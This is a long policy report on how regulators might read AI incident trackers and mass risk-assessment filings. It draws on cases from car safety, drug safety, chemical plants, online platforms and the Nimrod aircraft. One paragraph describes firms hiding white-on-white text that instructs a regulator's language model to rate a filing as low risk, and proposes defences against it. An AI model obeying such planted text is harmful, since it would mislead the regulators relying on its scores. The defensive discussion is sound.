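Trackers have been most useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes a classification of privacy risks built from 321 incidents and another of system failures built from 283. In the merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues, 43% of incidents involve people who deliberately misuse AI, for example for fraud or propaganda, and 13% involve unsafe or unreliable systems. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records name no organisation that provided or used the AI, so a regulator could not connect them to any company's filed risk assessment.

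These percentages describe the incidents that journalists report. Journalists are more likely to cover a celebrity deepfake than a slightly inaccurate credit score, so misuse may account for a smaller share of all incidents.

Trackers also show how companies and others respond to incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, using one news article for each, and could classify a response in 6,893. Many of the responses weren't covered by an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk, so the paper added four groups: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the tracker, 77% to 81% of the classified entries included at least one response from these groups.

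A regulator might conclude that companies' plans for handling failures leave out much of what happens afterward, such as lawsuits and denials. The figures can't show which responses work, because Popchanovska and colleagues recorded the responses that articles reported, whether or not anyone carried them out. Some events also appear more than once because the researchers did not remove duplicates between trackers.

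### Early warnings

There seems to be no documented case in which a tracker revealed a pattern of AI failures before it was widely known. The closest example is from 2026, when the AIID called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The post brought the problem more attention, but the number of deepfake incidents in the AIID had surged three years earlier, and journalists had written most of the reports.

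Delay is part of the reason. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the trackers' date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days after. The adjusted deepfake figures don't count as an early warning either, because Abraham and colleagues found the March 2022 rise in data that ran to September 2025. An analyst in April 2022 would have had only one month of higher figures.

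A tracker's editors could still notice a pattern that no single journalist had seen. If local newspapers in six countries each reported that software had rejected a job applicant with a career gap, an editor might see that all six employers used the same vendor. The articles would have to name the vendor, and volunteers or software would have to find those articles in six languages.

### Estimating what the trackers miss

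Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents neither contains. Suppose one tracker has 400 incidents and another has 300, with 60 in common. The first tracker has found 60 of the second tracker's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all incidents, its 400 incidents imply a total of 2,000:

400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

The overlap between the two trackers gives an estimate of about 2,000 incidents in total (400 × 300 ÷ 60). Together the trackers have found 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so they have missed about 1,360. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

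The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI trackers violate this assumption because they read the same news. Suppose there really are 2,000 incidents, and 200 of them are famous. The first tracker finds 160 of the famous ones and the second finds 150, so we can expect about 120 in common. Of the other 1,800, the trackers find 240 and 150, with about 20 in common. The lists still have 400 and 300 incidents, but now share 140:

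400 × 300 ÷ 140 ≈ 857

The estimate is less than half the true number. If the analyst can tell which incidents are famous, estimating the two groups separately corrects the error. This gives 160 × 150 ÷ 120 = 200 famous incidents and 240 × 150 ÷ 20 = 1,800 others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly divides incidents by period or region before estimating how many went unrecorded and how many people died in them. For AI, an analyst could divide incidents by language, type of harm and size of company.

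Such a division cannot count incidents that never reach the news. If another 3,000 harms occurred that no journalist could have discovered, the calculation would still give 2,000 at best. The career-gap problem would probably be among those 3,000.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If the analyst fails to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents because the trackers describe them differently, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,667. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the real trackers, they instructed the language model to keep uncertain matches separate. This avoids deleting real incidents but leaves some duplicates, which would make an estimate too high. They found 2,872 incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC combined and another 6,129 only in AIM. These totals don't show how many incidents two trackers shared, but someone could try to count them from the data the researchers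 have released.

Even with good data, the estimate depends on the choice of method. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied six methods to overlapping lists of people who had served in the 1991 Gulf War and developed the nerve disease ALS. The estimates ranged from 40 to 53 cases. The lists also missed more cases among those who served in the war than among other military personnel, so they understated the difference between the two groups.

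A regulator would do better to compare an AI incident tracker with a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as complaints to an employment agency. The MIT tracker would be useless as a second source because all its incidents come from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

### Comparing trackers with company filings

Trackers include incidents that companies would prefer not to discuss, and they cover countries and industries where nobody has to file anything. Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged data, 6,771 involve no company registered with the US securities regulator. Anyone can read the entries and check the articles behind them. But many entries are allegations, which a regulator would have to investigate before acting.

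Company filings can cover systems that have never been in the news and can include the number of people each system affects, which news stories rarely include. Without filings, a regulator can't tell whether a product is missing from the trackers because it is safe or because few people have heard of it.

Companies also hold the evidence needed to explain a failure. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, causes harm, investigators need logs of what it did, documents about how its developer built it, and information about the tools it used, such as a web browser. Public trackers usually lack this information because it can be sensitive. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a separate tracker with required fields for how an agent failed, but someone with access to the details would still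 have to complete those fields.

A regulator could use the filings to follow up on a tracker entry. If a newspaper reported that one employer's software had rejected applicants with career gaps, the regulator could use filings that named the product to find the other 299 employers that used it, then ask all of them for their figures.

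## The staff and software needed to read the filings

If all 52,326 businesses on the California privacy agency's list submitted a full risk assessment, and an official spent half an hour on each, the reading would take about 26,000 hours. One person works roughly 1,750 hours a year, so that is about 15 staff years, not counting time spent questioning companies. Software can now do much of this reading, but it helps less with finding out which of the suspicious filings describe a real problem.

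### Reading time and staff numbers

The estimate of 15 staff years could be too high or too low. If only a fifth of the businesses had to file, three staff years would be enough. But many businesses will conduct several assessments, and half an hour is too short to read a hundred pages properly. California has avoided this workload for now by asking for a short form. Any regulator that collects complete assessments would face it, as would California if it requested full reports in bulk.

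The California agency has a budget of about $19.7 million for the year to June 2027 (Chitambira 2026, *Administrative & Budget Update*). It had 53 authorised posts until June 2026, according to Chitambira's February update, and has since gained nine. Fifteen full-time readers would fill about a quarter of its 62 posts. The agency asked for $1.6 million for six enforcement posts, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. At that rate, 15 readers would cost about $4 million a year, or a fifth of the budget.

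The agency requested the nine new posts for other work. Four people would handle complaints and investigations, two would pursue unregistered data brokers and one would manage contracts, according to the Senate committee's paper. The other two would work on a website where people can ask data brokers to delete their data (California Assembly Budget Committee, 2026). An Audits Division, which the agency announced in February 2026, will process the risk assessment filings, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Audits Are Here* (2026). In August 2026, the agency's chief auditor still listed the submission portal and the capacity to audit risk assessments as things to build (Ross, *Audits Update*, 2026). The agency has estimated the one-off cost of new web forms at $44,625 (CPPA).

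The European Commission's AI Office is larger, with more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its regulation and safety units together employed 71 people in summer 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). McNeil (2026) puts the number of new staff at 38 (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The office has well over 100 responsibilities (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*), including supervising the developers of general-purpose models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for that task alone by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

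National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most other AI systems in the EU, including most of those that need an impact assessment. If an authority received 2,000 questionnaires, one official could read them all in about seven months. Expertise may be a bigger problem than reading time, because each of the 27 countries will need people who understand credit scoring, insurance pricing and the software that public employers use for hiring.

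### Triage and rare problems

Software can score every filing so that staff read only those with high scores. How well this works depends on the share of serious problems the software misses and the share of harmless filings it flags.

Suppose 1% of the 52,326 filings, or 523, hide a serious problem. The software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Real problems flagged: 523 × 0.90 ≈ 471

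Harmless filings flagged: 51,803 × 0.05 ≈ 2,590

Staff now have about 3,060 filings to examine instead of 52,326, but only about 470 of them, or 15%, contain a serious problem. Checking all 3,060, at one seven-hour day each, would take about 12 staff years, almost as long as skimming all 52,326.

The rarer the problem, the worse this gets. The table keeps the same two error rates and changes only how common serious problems are.

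| Filings with a serious problem | Real problems flagged | Harmless filings flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,709 | 2,355 | 67% |
| 1% | 471 | 2,590 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 47 | 2,614 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2,616 | 0.2% |

A new kind of failure starts out in the bottom row. Staff who found nothing wrong in 500 consecutive flagged filings would probably stop taking the flags seriously, and might dismiss a correct one. The software may also catch far fewer than 90% of new failures, since its designers tested it on failures they already knew about.

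Better software helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If the program in the 1% example caught every serious problem, staff would have 52 more real cases but the same 2,590 false alarms. If it instead flagged only 0.5% of harmless filings, rather than 5%, there would be 259 false alarms, and almost two thirds of the flagged filings would have serious problems.

A regulator could also run a second program and examine only the filings that both programs flag. If the second program had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 420 real problems and 130 harmless filings would remain. But two language models may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the regulator would then gain much less.

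A regulator would struggle to find out what the software has missed. In the 1% example, 52 serious problems remain among about 49,000 unflagged filings, or about one in a thousand. A regulator that carefully examined 1,000 of these at random could expect to find one, but might easily find none and conclude that the software had missed nothing.

### General Motors' ignition switches

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), missed a deadly defect although it had received the evidence. In some General Motors (GM) cars, the driver's knee could knock the ignition key from "run" to "accessory". This shut down the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and could stop the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM notified NHTSA of a recall in February 2014 and had recalled 8.7 million cars by June 2015. The U.S. Department of Transportation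 Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) puts the toll at more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

NHTSA had received information about the switch since 2003. By the time of the recall, it had 9,266 complaints from the public about these cars, and GM had sent it about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. Many may have been about other faults, but some described this one exactly. In June 2005, an owner wrote that her Chevrolet Cobalt had shut off three times while she was driving, and that a service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee.

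The NHTSA office that looks for defects had 41 staff in 2015, 13 of whom helped choose what to investigate. One person read every new complaint, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent roughly half of each day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left him less than 45 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% to eight colleagues for a closer look. From 2013 until the recall, he passed on 27 of the 926 complaints about the recalled cars, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 were reports of front air bags failing to open, but his colleagues pursued none of the 11 because they saw no trend or only a minimal hazard.

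Inconsistent codes hid the pattern as well. Manufacturers had 24 codes to describe faults in cars with some 15,000 parts, and NHTSA's staff declined to advise them on which to use. GM coded one report of a knee hitting the keys as "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another as "Electrical". NHTSA's contractors put a similar complaint under headlight switches. Staff also told the Inspector General that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire.

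In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper wrote in a report on a fatal crash that the ignition switch was the likely reason the air bags had not opened. The trooper cited five complaints about Cobalts switching off, all from NHTSA's own website. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report that year, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags.

Later in 2007 an employee proposed an investigation into air bags in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel turned it down without recording why. According to staff, the panel thought the air bags had not inflated because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator had also calculated that complaints about these cars were no more frequent than complaints about similar cars. The panel wanted someone to keep watching the problem, but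 the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

Few of the people doing this work were trained for it. Three of those who reviewed air bag complaints had no training in air bags. Those who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics and no estimate of what the tests would show if no car had a defect, so they couldn't tell a sign of a defect from random variation.

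In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in the .docx format, which NHTSA's program for sorting field reports couldn't read. Staff didn't discover the problem until after the recall, before which they had reviewed only one of 13 air bag reports that may have concerned the switch. An AI regulator could prevent this particular failure by checking daily that the number of filings its software has processed matches the number received.

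A modern language model would probably have helped, since it could compare all 9,266 complaints and group those that mention knees or key rings. However, the trooper had already given NHTSA the answer, but its staff did not know enough about air bags to recognise it. An AI regulator could miss the career-gap problem in the same way if nobody on its staff understood how ranking software works.

### A single database for US safety reports

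In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven databases of safety reports. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* dates the announcement to 11 March. The system first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

The old databases handled about six million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA. That is only about $6 per report, but it is nearly twice the California agency's entire budget, and it presumably excludes the pay of the experts who assess the reports. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, or roughly two thirds of the old cost.

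The new system lets users search one dashboard instead of several, and the FDA publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. The agency also promises better tools for analysis and for connecting other software to the data. These changes should especially help outside researchers. For example, a researcher who suspects that an app and a drug cause harm together would no longer have to combine two databases with different formats.

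Merging the databases doesn't add reports that nobody sent or information that reporters left out, such as the date or software version in a device report. Faster publication may also bring more false alarms, because journalists and lawyers can now calculate disproportionality from reports that arrived the same day. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* points out that it is unclear how the FDA will check the credibility of reports it publishes in real time.

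Several US states and 27 EU countries are about to build their own systems for AI filings. If they agreed now to use the same product names and codes for types of harm, they could search one another's files from the start and avoid the expense of merging databases later.

### Language models as readers

Jaworski and Sutton compared Gemini 3 Flash with a person on 474 passages from UK annual reports, in one of the more detailed tests of a language model on company documents.

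| What the passage contains | Passages, according to the person | Share the model found | Share of the model's labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses AI | 147 | 97% | 57% |
| A risk from AI | 101 | 97% | 82% |
| A named or unnamed AI supplier | 33 | 91% | 67% |
| Harm that AI has caused | 0 | – | 0% (0 of 40) |

The model found about 143 of the 147 passages about a company's use of AI, but it also wrongly labelled over 100 others. A regulator that counted the labels would get about 250, or 70% too many. This may be acceptable for triage, since a person can discard the extra passages, but it is a more serious fault in statistics on how many companies use AI.

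The harm label illustrates the problem with rare events, because all 40 passages the model labelled as harm in the test were false alarms. The model applied that label only nine times in the final analysis of all 24,189 passages, so the test probably used different settings.

The model did worst at identifying the type of risk a passage described. Jaworski and Sutton measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that both the person and the model assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If the person assigned "cybersecurity" and the model assigned "cybersecurity" and "regulation", the score would be 0.5. The average for the ten types of risk was 0.33. The researchers believe, plausibly, that many of the model's additional labels were correct and the person had missed them.

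The test has two weaknesses besides its reliance on one person. The researchers corrected the person's labels after reviewing only the passages on which the person and the model disagreed, so mistakes that both made would have remained. The passages also came from 15 large companies, whose reports may be clearer than a small employer's risk assessment.

Drug regulators have tried automated reading for longer. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed the results at the FDA and in industry. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant items that a program finds (recall) with the share of its findings that are correct (precision):

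F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect program scores 1. Programs scored 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation, 0.76 to 0.79 for judging whether a reaction was serious, and 0.71 for judging whether the drug had caused it. They scored only 0.36 for finding the exact words that described the reaction. Ball and Dal Pan concluded that people still had to check the programs' output, and that full automation would need a score close to 1.

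These programs predate today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what software can do in 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, scored by the same formula, got about 0.89 for recognising passages about risk and 0.72 for recognising the use of AI, although these tasks differ from those in drug safety. The language model that Allmendinger and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly with a person on AI incidents.

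Experts decide whether a drug caused a reaction by weighing the timing, the patient's other illnesses and much else, and nobody has written down exactly how they do it. This argument of Ball and Dal Pan's has dated less than their scores. A current model can attempt the judgment without step-by-step rules, but a regulator would struggle to check its answers because the experts themselves sometimes disagree. Ball and Dal Pan suggested starting with an easier task, picking out reports with too little information to assess, on which programs already scored above 0.80. For AI filings, software could make this check on the day a filing arrives and ask the company for the missing details.

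### Companies that write for the software

Testing software on old documents can overstate how accurate it will be once companies know about it. Car makers that wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire" were already choosing words with the sorting system in mind. Language models make this easier. A company can ask a model whether anything in its draft would worry a regulator, then rewrite the draft until the answer is no, without having to say anything false.

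Suppose this rewriting hides half of the serious problems that the software would otherwise have caught. In the earlier example, the software would flag about 235 real problems instead of 471. The 2,590 false alarms would remain, since companies without a problem have less reason to adjust their wording. The share of flags that point to real problems would fall from 15% to 8%, and the companies that tried hardest to hide a problem would be the least likely to be flagged.

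A cruder method is to add hidden text to the document, such as white text on a white background, instructing the model to rate the filing as low risk. A regulator can guard against this by accepting only plain text in fixed fields, and could treat any hidden instruction as grounds for an inspection.

Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make it harder for companies to tailor their filings to them. But a company that faces an inspection may reasonably want to know why the regulator chose it, and leaks are likely if thousands of companies want to know how the scoring works. Basing the scores on facts that are hard to reword, such as the number of applicants rejected or the result of a prescribed test, and inspecting some companies at random would be safer. A company can still lie about a number, but an inspector can check it against the company's records.

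NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check these reports, and the head of its defects office told auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of deaths and injuries. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA's staff asked the company about inconsistencies, but the agency took no action until the company itself admitted the omission in October 2014.

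### Does software remove the limit?

Software has arguably solved the problem of reading the filings. Even if a model cost a dollar per assessment, it could read all 52,326 for less than half of the $129,035 a year that the California agency budgeted for complaints and filings. It would check the last filing as thoroughly as the first and could compare each one with every other, which no regulator could afford enough staff to do.

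The California agency's experience with complaints suggests that investigation would then become the bottleneck. The agency received more than 6,000 complaints in 2025, and each of its enforcement attorneys has about 58 cases, far above its target. Thousands of cases await investigation, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. The attorneys spend about a quarter of their time reviewing new complaints because other staff could not keep up.

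If software took over that review completely, the attorneys would have a third more time for investigations. This would be a real gain, but it would not clear a backlog of thousands. Faster review might even lengthen the queue, because most complaints fall within the agency's powers and would reach enforcement sooner.

The same would happen with risk assessments. In the 1% example, checking the flagged filings would take about 12 staff years. If staff then spent 100 hours on each of the 471 real problems, obtaining records, testing the system and hearing the company's side, that would take another 27 staff years. Perfect software could remove the false alarms, but staff would still need those 27 years to investigate the real problems.

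Software may shorten investigations too. A program could generate thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap, run them through the ranking software and compare the rankings within hours. But the regulator would first need access to the software, which a vendor might resist, and if the company disputed the result, officials would have to defend it in court. Getting access and defending the result depend more on legal powers and experienced staff than on reading speed.

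A regulator could therefore choose its selection method to fit the number of cases it can investigate. NHTSA also had few investigators, but it took the questionable approach of favouring cases that were likely to end in a recall. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in one. Some employees told auditors that they had stopped proposing certain kinds of cases because managers had rejected similar ones. An agency that wants to find new kinds of failure has to accept more investigations that find nothing.

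California's Audits Division plans to examine whole sectors and publish what it finds, starting with gig-economy platforms. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that Ross told the agency's board the division would take a "risk and harm-based approach" instead of conducting formulaic audits. If the division chose hiring software next and requested full reports from 500 employers, one person could read them all in about seven weeks. The reports might not name the vendors, so the division would have to ask for the names. It would then have most of the year left to test the products.

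## What regulators have learned from risk assessments filed in other fields

Regulators already collect risk assessments in bulk from chemical plants and online platforms. They have learned more from the plants' assessments, which must report past accidents on the same form as hazards. The platforms mostly describe risks and safeguards in their own words, so regulators mainly learn what the companies are willing to disclose.

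### Chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Texas killed 23. The US Congress then told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on chemical accidents. Since 1999, facilities that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals have had to file a Risk Management Plan at least every five years. They must list the chemicals and the largest amount of each on site, estimate how far a worst-case release would spread, and describe safeguards such as staff training. They must also report every accident in the previous five years that killed or injured someone or did significant damage.

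*Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first two rounds of filings, with funding and staff from the EPA.

| | 1999–2000 | 2004–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities that filed | 15,145 | 12,065 |
| Accidents in the previous five years | 1,896 | 1,214 |
| Facilities with at least one accident | 1,173 (7.7%) | 774 (6.4%) |
| Workers injured | 1,923 | 1,347 |
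| Workers killed | 32 | 44 |

The best guide to which facilities had accidents was the amount of dangerous chemicals they held. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, a study of the first round led by Michael Elliott, gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, the researchers divided the largest amount on site by the EPA's threshold and took the logarithm to base 2, which counts the doublings. They then added up the results:

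Hazard score = sum of log₂(amount on site ÷ threshold)

The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, so a plant with eight times that amount (20,000 pounds) and nothing else scores log₂ 8, or 3. A plant with three chemicals at twice their thresholds also scores 3. Fewer than 4% of facilities with a score below 5 had reported an accident, compared with about 40% of those with a score between 50 and 150. The share was also higher at larger facilities, at nearly 30% for those with 1,000 employees and under 3% for those with fewer than ten.

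An inspector could use the score to choose among plants that have not yet had an accident. But the researchers compared the chemicals a plant held when it filed with accidents from the five years before. A test of prediction would use scores from the first round to forecast accidents in the second. More than 10,000 facilities filed in both rounds, so the data exist, but nobody had run this test by 2007.

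Researchers learned more by linking the plans to other records. They matched 2,023 facilities to their parent companies' accounts and found that doubling a parent's debt-to-equity ratio was associated with a 12% higher risk of injury. Facilities in counties where more than a fifth of residents were Black had 1.85 times the accident risk of those in counties where fewer than 1% were, after adjusting for size and hazard score. The researchers could not establish what caused these associations, but an inspector could still use them to decide where to look first.

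The researchers also compared the plans with records of everyday workplace injuries and illnesses. After adjusting for hazard, they found no statistically significant link between these and large accidents, although many safety managers believe that a company that prevents small injuries will also prevent large accidents. An AI regulator might likewise be wrong to assume that a company with few routine complaints is unlikely to have a serious failure.

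Most of these comparisons were possible because each plan listed both a facility's hazards and its accidents. If plants had reported accidents to one agency and chemicals to another, the researchers would have had to match thousands of facilities between the two sets of files. They had to do this for the workplace injury records, and Kleindorfer and colleagues write that there is still no easy way to link those records to the plans.

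A low reporting threshold also helped. A US plant must report an accident that injures even one employee badly enough to need medical treatment. The EU's Seveso II directive required reports of on-site injuries only when at least six people were in hospital for at least 24 hours. Between 2000 and 2005, EU countries reported only 20 to 29 major accidents a year, too few to compare many kinds of plant. US plants reported about ten times as many. If an AI law covers only catastrophic incidents, its regulator will have the same problem.

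The descriptions of safeguards were much less useful. Kleindorfer and colleagues concluded that researchers still knew little about which safety management systems prevent major accidents. They suspected that written procedures mattered less than how companies carried them out. A form can record that a plant trains its staff, but not whether the staff follow that training.

#### Errors and missing plants

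Facilities made mistakes even on simple questions. They reported more than 40 deaths of firefighters and other members of the public in the first round, and another 25 deaths of emergency responders in the second, but none of these deaths had happened. In the first round, 11% of facilities gave a longitude outside the United States, often because they had left out a minus sign.

To find out why, the team interviewed seven groups of people who had worked on the filings. Some thought they had to report any large release, while others thought they only had to report one that did harm. One company reported damage to its own property only above $250,000. Some plants counted chemicals in parked rail cars and others didn't. A plant could also avoid filing by leaving a chemical in a rail car or disconnecting a pipe between two tanks, without making its neighbours any safer. The EPA clarified several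 instructions before the second round.

The team argues that random mistakes would hide links between hazards and accidents, not create them, so the true links are probably stronger than those it found. That is a fair defence of the comparisons, but it doesn't make the totals reliable. Companies filing AI risk assessments would also have to report things that are harder to define than pounds of chlorine. If chemical companies disagreed about what counted as an accident, employers will surely disagree about what counts as a serious failure of hiring software.

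Many plants also never filed. The EPA had expected more than 66,000 filings and received 15,145. About half of the expected filers no longer had to file after Congress exempted some fuels. Many others reduced their stocks below the threshold, which may have made them safer, and some may have ignored the rule.

The data are weakest on whether the rule worked. Among 10,446 facilities that filed in both rounds, reported accidents fell 21.5%, from 1,477 to 1,160, but accidents with consequences outside the plant did not fall. The team thought changes in what companies chose to report could explain some or all of the decline.

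A similar argument is under way now. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* describes a February 2026 plan to cut back the duties, including some that the agency believes lack specific supporting data. The plan was still a proposal in August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The EPA argues that existing prevention programmes are sufficient because accidents fell between 2014 and 2023. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) replies that these figures predate the main parts of the stricter 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents in those years affected people or property outside the plants. Both sides' figures depend on the filings, which aren't enough to determine whether the stricter rule is worth its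 cost.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Each company also pays for an independent audit and publishes both the assessment and the audit report. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that regulators spent the following 12 months going through the first set, though it came from only about two dozen services.

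In November 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, and the European Commission published a first overview of systemic risks online. The board compiled it from the published assessments and audits, according to the children's rights network Eurochild. The Polish regulator's summary, UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), mentions child abuse material and dangerous or counterfeit products, such as toys and cosmetics. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* adds mental health and the effects of generative AI. Regulators could have learned that these risks exist without the assessments.

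The 48-page overview relied on data from the platforms themselves, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The regulators judged that platforms generally managed their risks effectively, but it is hard to put much weight on that judgment because platforms have an interest in describing their safeguards as effective.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate in the first and second rounds of assessments, and found no substantive change in how they understood or responded to these risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), which concentrates on social media, also found gaps in the regulators' own account of risks and safeguards. The European Board for Digital Services published a second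 overview in July 2026, with more attention to protecting minors.

The Commission learned something more specific when it checked the assessment filed by Temu, an online marketplace, against its own evidence. A mystery shopping exercise found that Temu's customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu's October 2024 assessment was inaccurate and relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission might have noticed the vagueness just by reading the assessment, but it needed the mystery shopping to show that the assessment was wrong. An AI regulator could similarly send made-up CVs to a hiring system and compare the results with the company's assessment.

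The UK's Online Safety Act also requires online services to assess their risks. The regulator, Ofcom, asks them to rate 17 kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism and fraud, from negligible to high risk. In March 2025 it requested assessments from the largest services and some smaller, riskier ones. The shared scale makes the assessments easy to compare. If nine companies with similar video apps rated child grooming as a high risk and a tenth rated it as low, Ofcom could ask the tenth for its evidence. The tenth might have good reasons, such as an app without private messages.

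In October 2025 Ofcom also fined the message board 4chan £20,000, partly for refusing to hand over its risk assessment. Such a fine enforces the duty to file but doesn't improve the quality of the assessments. Campaigners complain that a service can comply with the law by adopting the safety measures in Ofcom's codes, even if its own assessment identified a risk that those measures don't cover. If so, companies have little reason to look for unusual risks, which are the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

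### The Nimrod safety case

A detailed risk assessment can do harm if people trust it without checking. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct that the designers had put close to the fuel tanks decades earlier.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, a document that sets out a system's hazards and the argument that it is acceptably safe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

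According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to support a conclusion they had already reached. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly.

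This is strong evidence against relying on filings. The document failed to help and also gave people a reason to stop worrying. An employer that has used ranking software for five years without a complaint may likewise assume the software is safe when it writes its assessment, and the regulator's stamp could then reassure everyone else.

But most of the failures were in the checking. Counting the open hazards would have shown that the work was unfinished. In 2004 a hot air duct had burst on another Nimrod, and nobody used that incident to reconsider the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such documents but make them shorter and easier to understand. He suggested the name "risk case", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

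Still, more checking might not have been enough. QinetiQ's job was to check, but it shared the general confidence in the aircraft. A reviewer who reads only the document will probably look for gaps in its argument, while one who has to compare it with the aircraft's leaks, fires and repairs will find it harder to assume that all is well. AI regulators should therefore ask for records of actual failures along with the assessment, and have somebody compare the two.

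### What AI developers expect to go wrong

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for AI as a whole in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 461,181 model cards, pages on which developers describe a model and its limitations, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risk, and in 52,983 of these the developer had left the site's template text unchanged. After removing these and exact copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with distinct text about risks, or about one in 170 of all the cards.

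The researchers used a language model to sort the risks into seven types, and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table shows the five types that developers mentioned most.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Errors and technical limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
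| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing a model, such as biased answers or trouble with long texts. They rarely mentioned how people might misuse it, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents. When they did mention misuse, they were often vague. The card for one video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", without mentioning that criminals might use such faces to deceive people.

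The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. News coverage probably inflates the share of misuse among recorded incidents, as it does other tracker figures. The developers' shares also include copied text, so one popular paragraph about bias can count hundreds of times. These shares also don't measure how likely developers think each risk is. A developer who lists nine technical limitations and one kind of fraud may well consider the fraud more likely.

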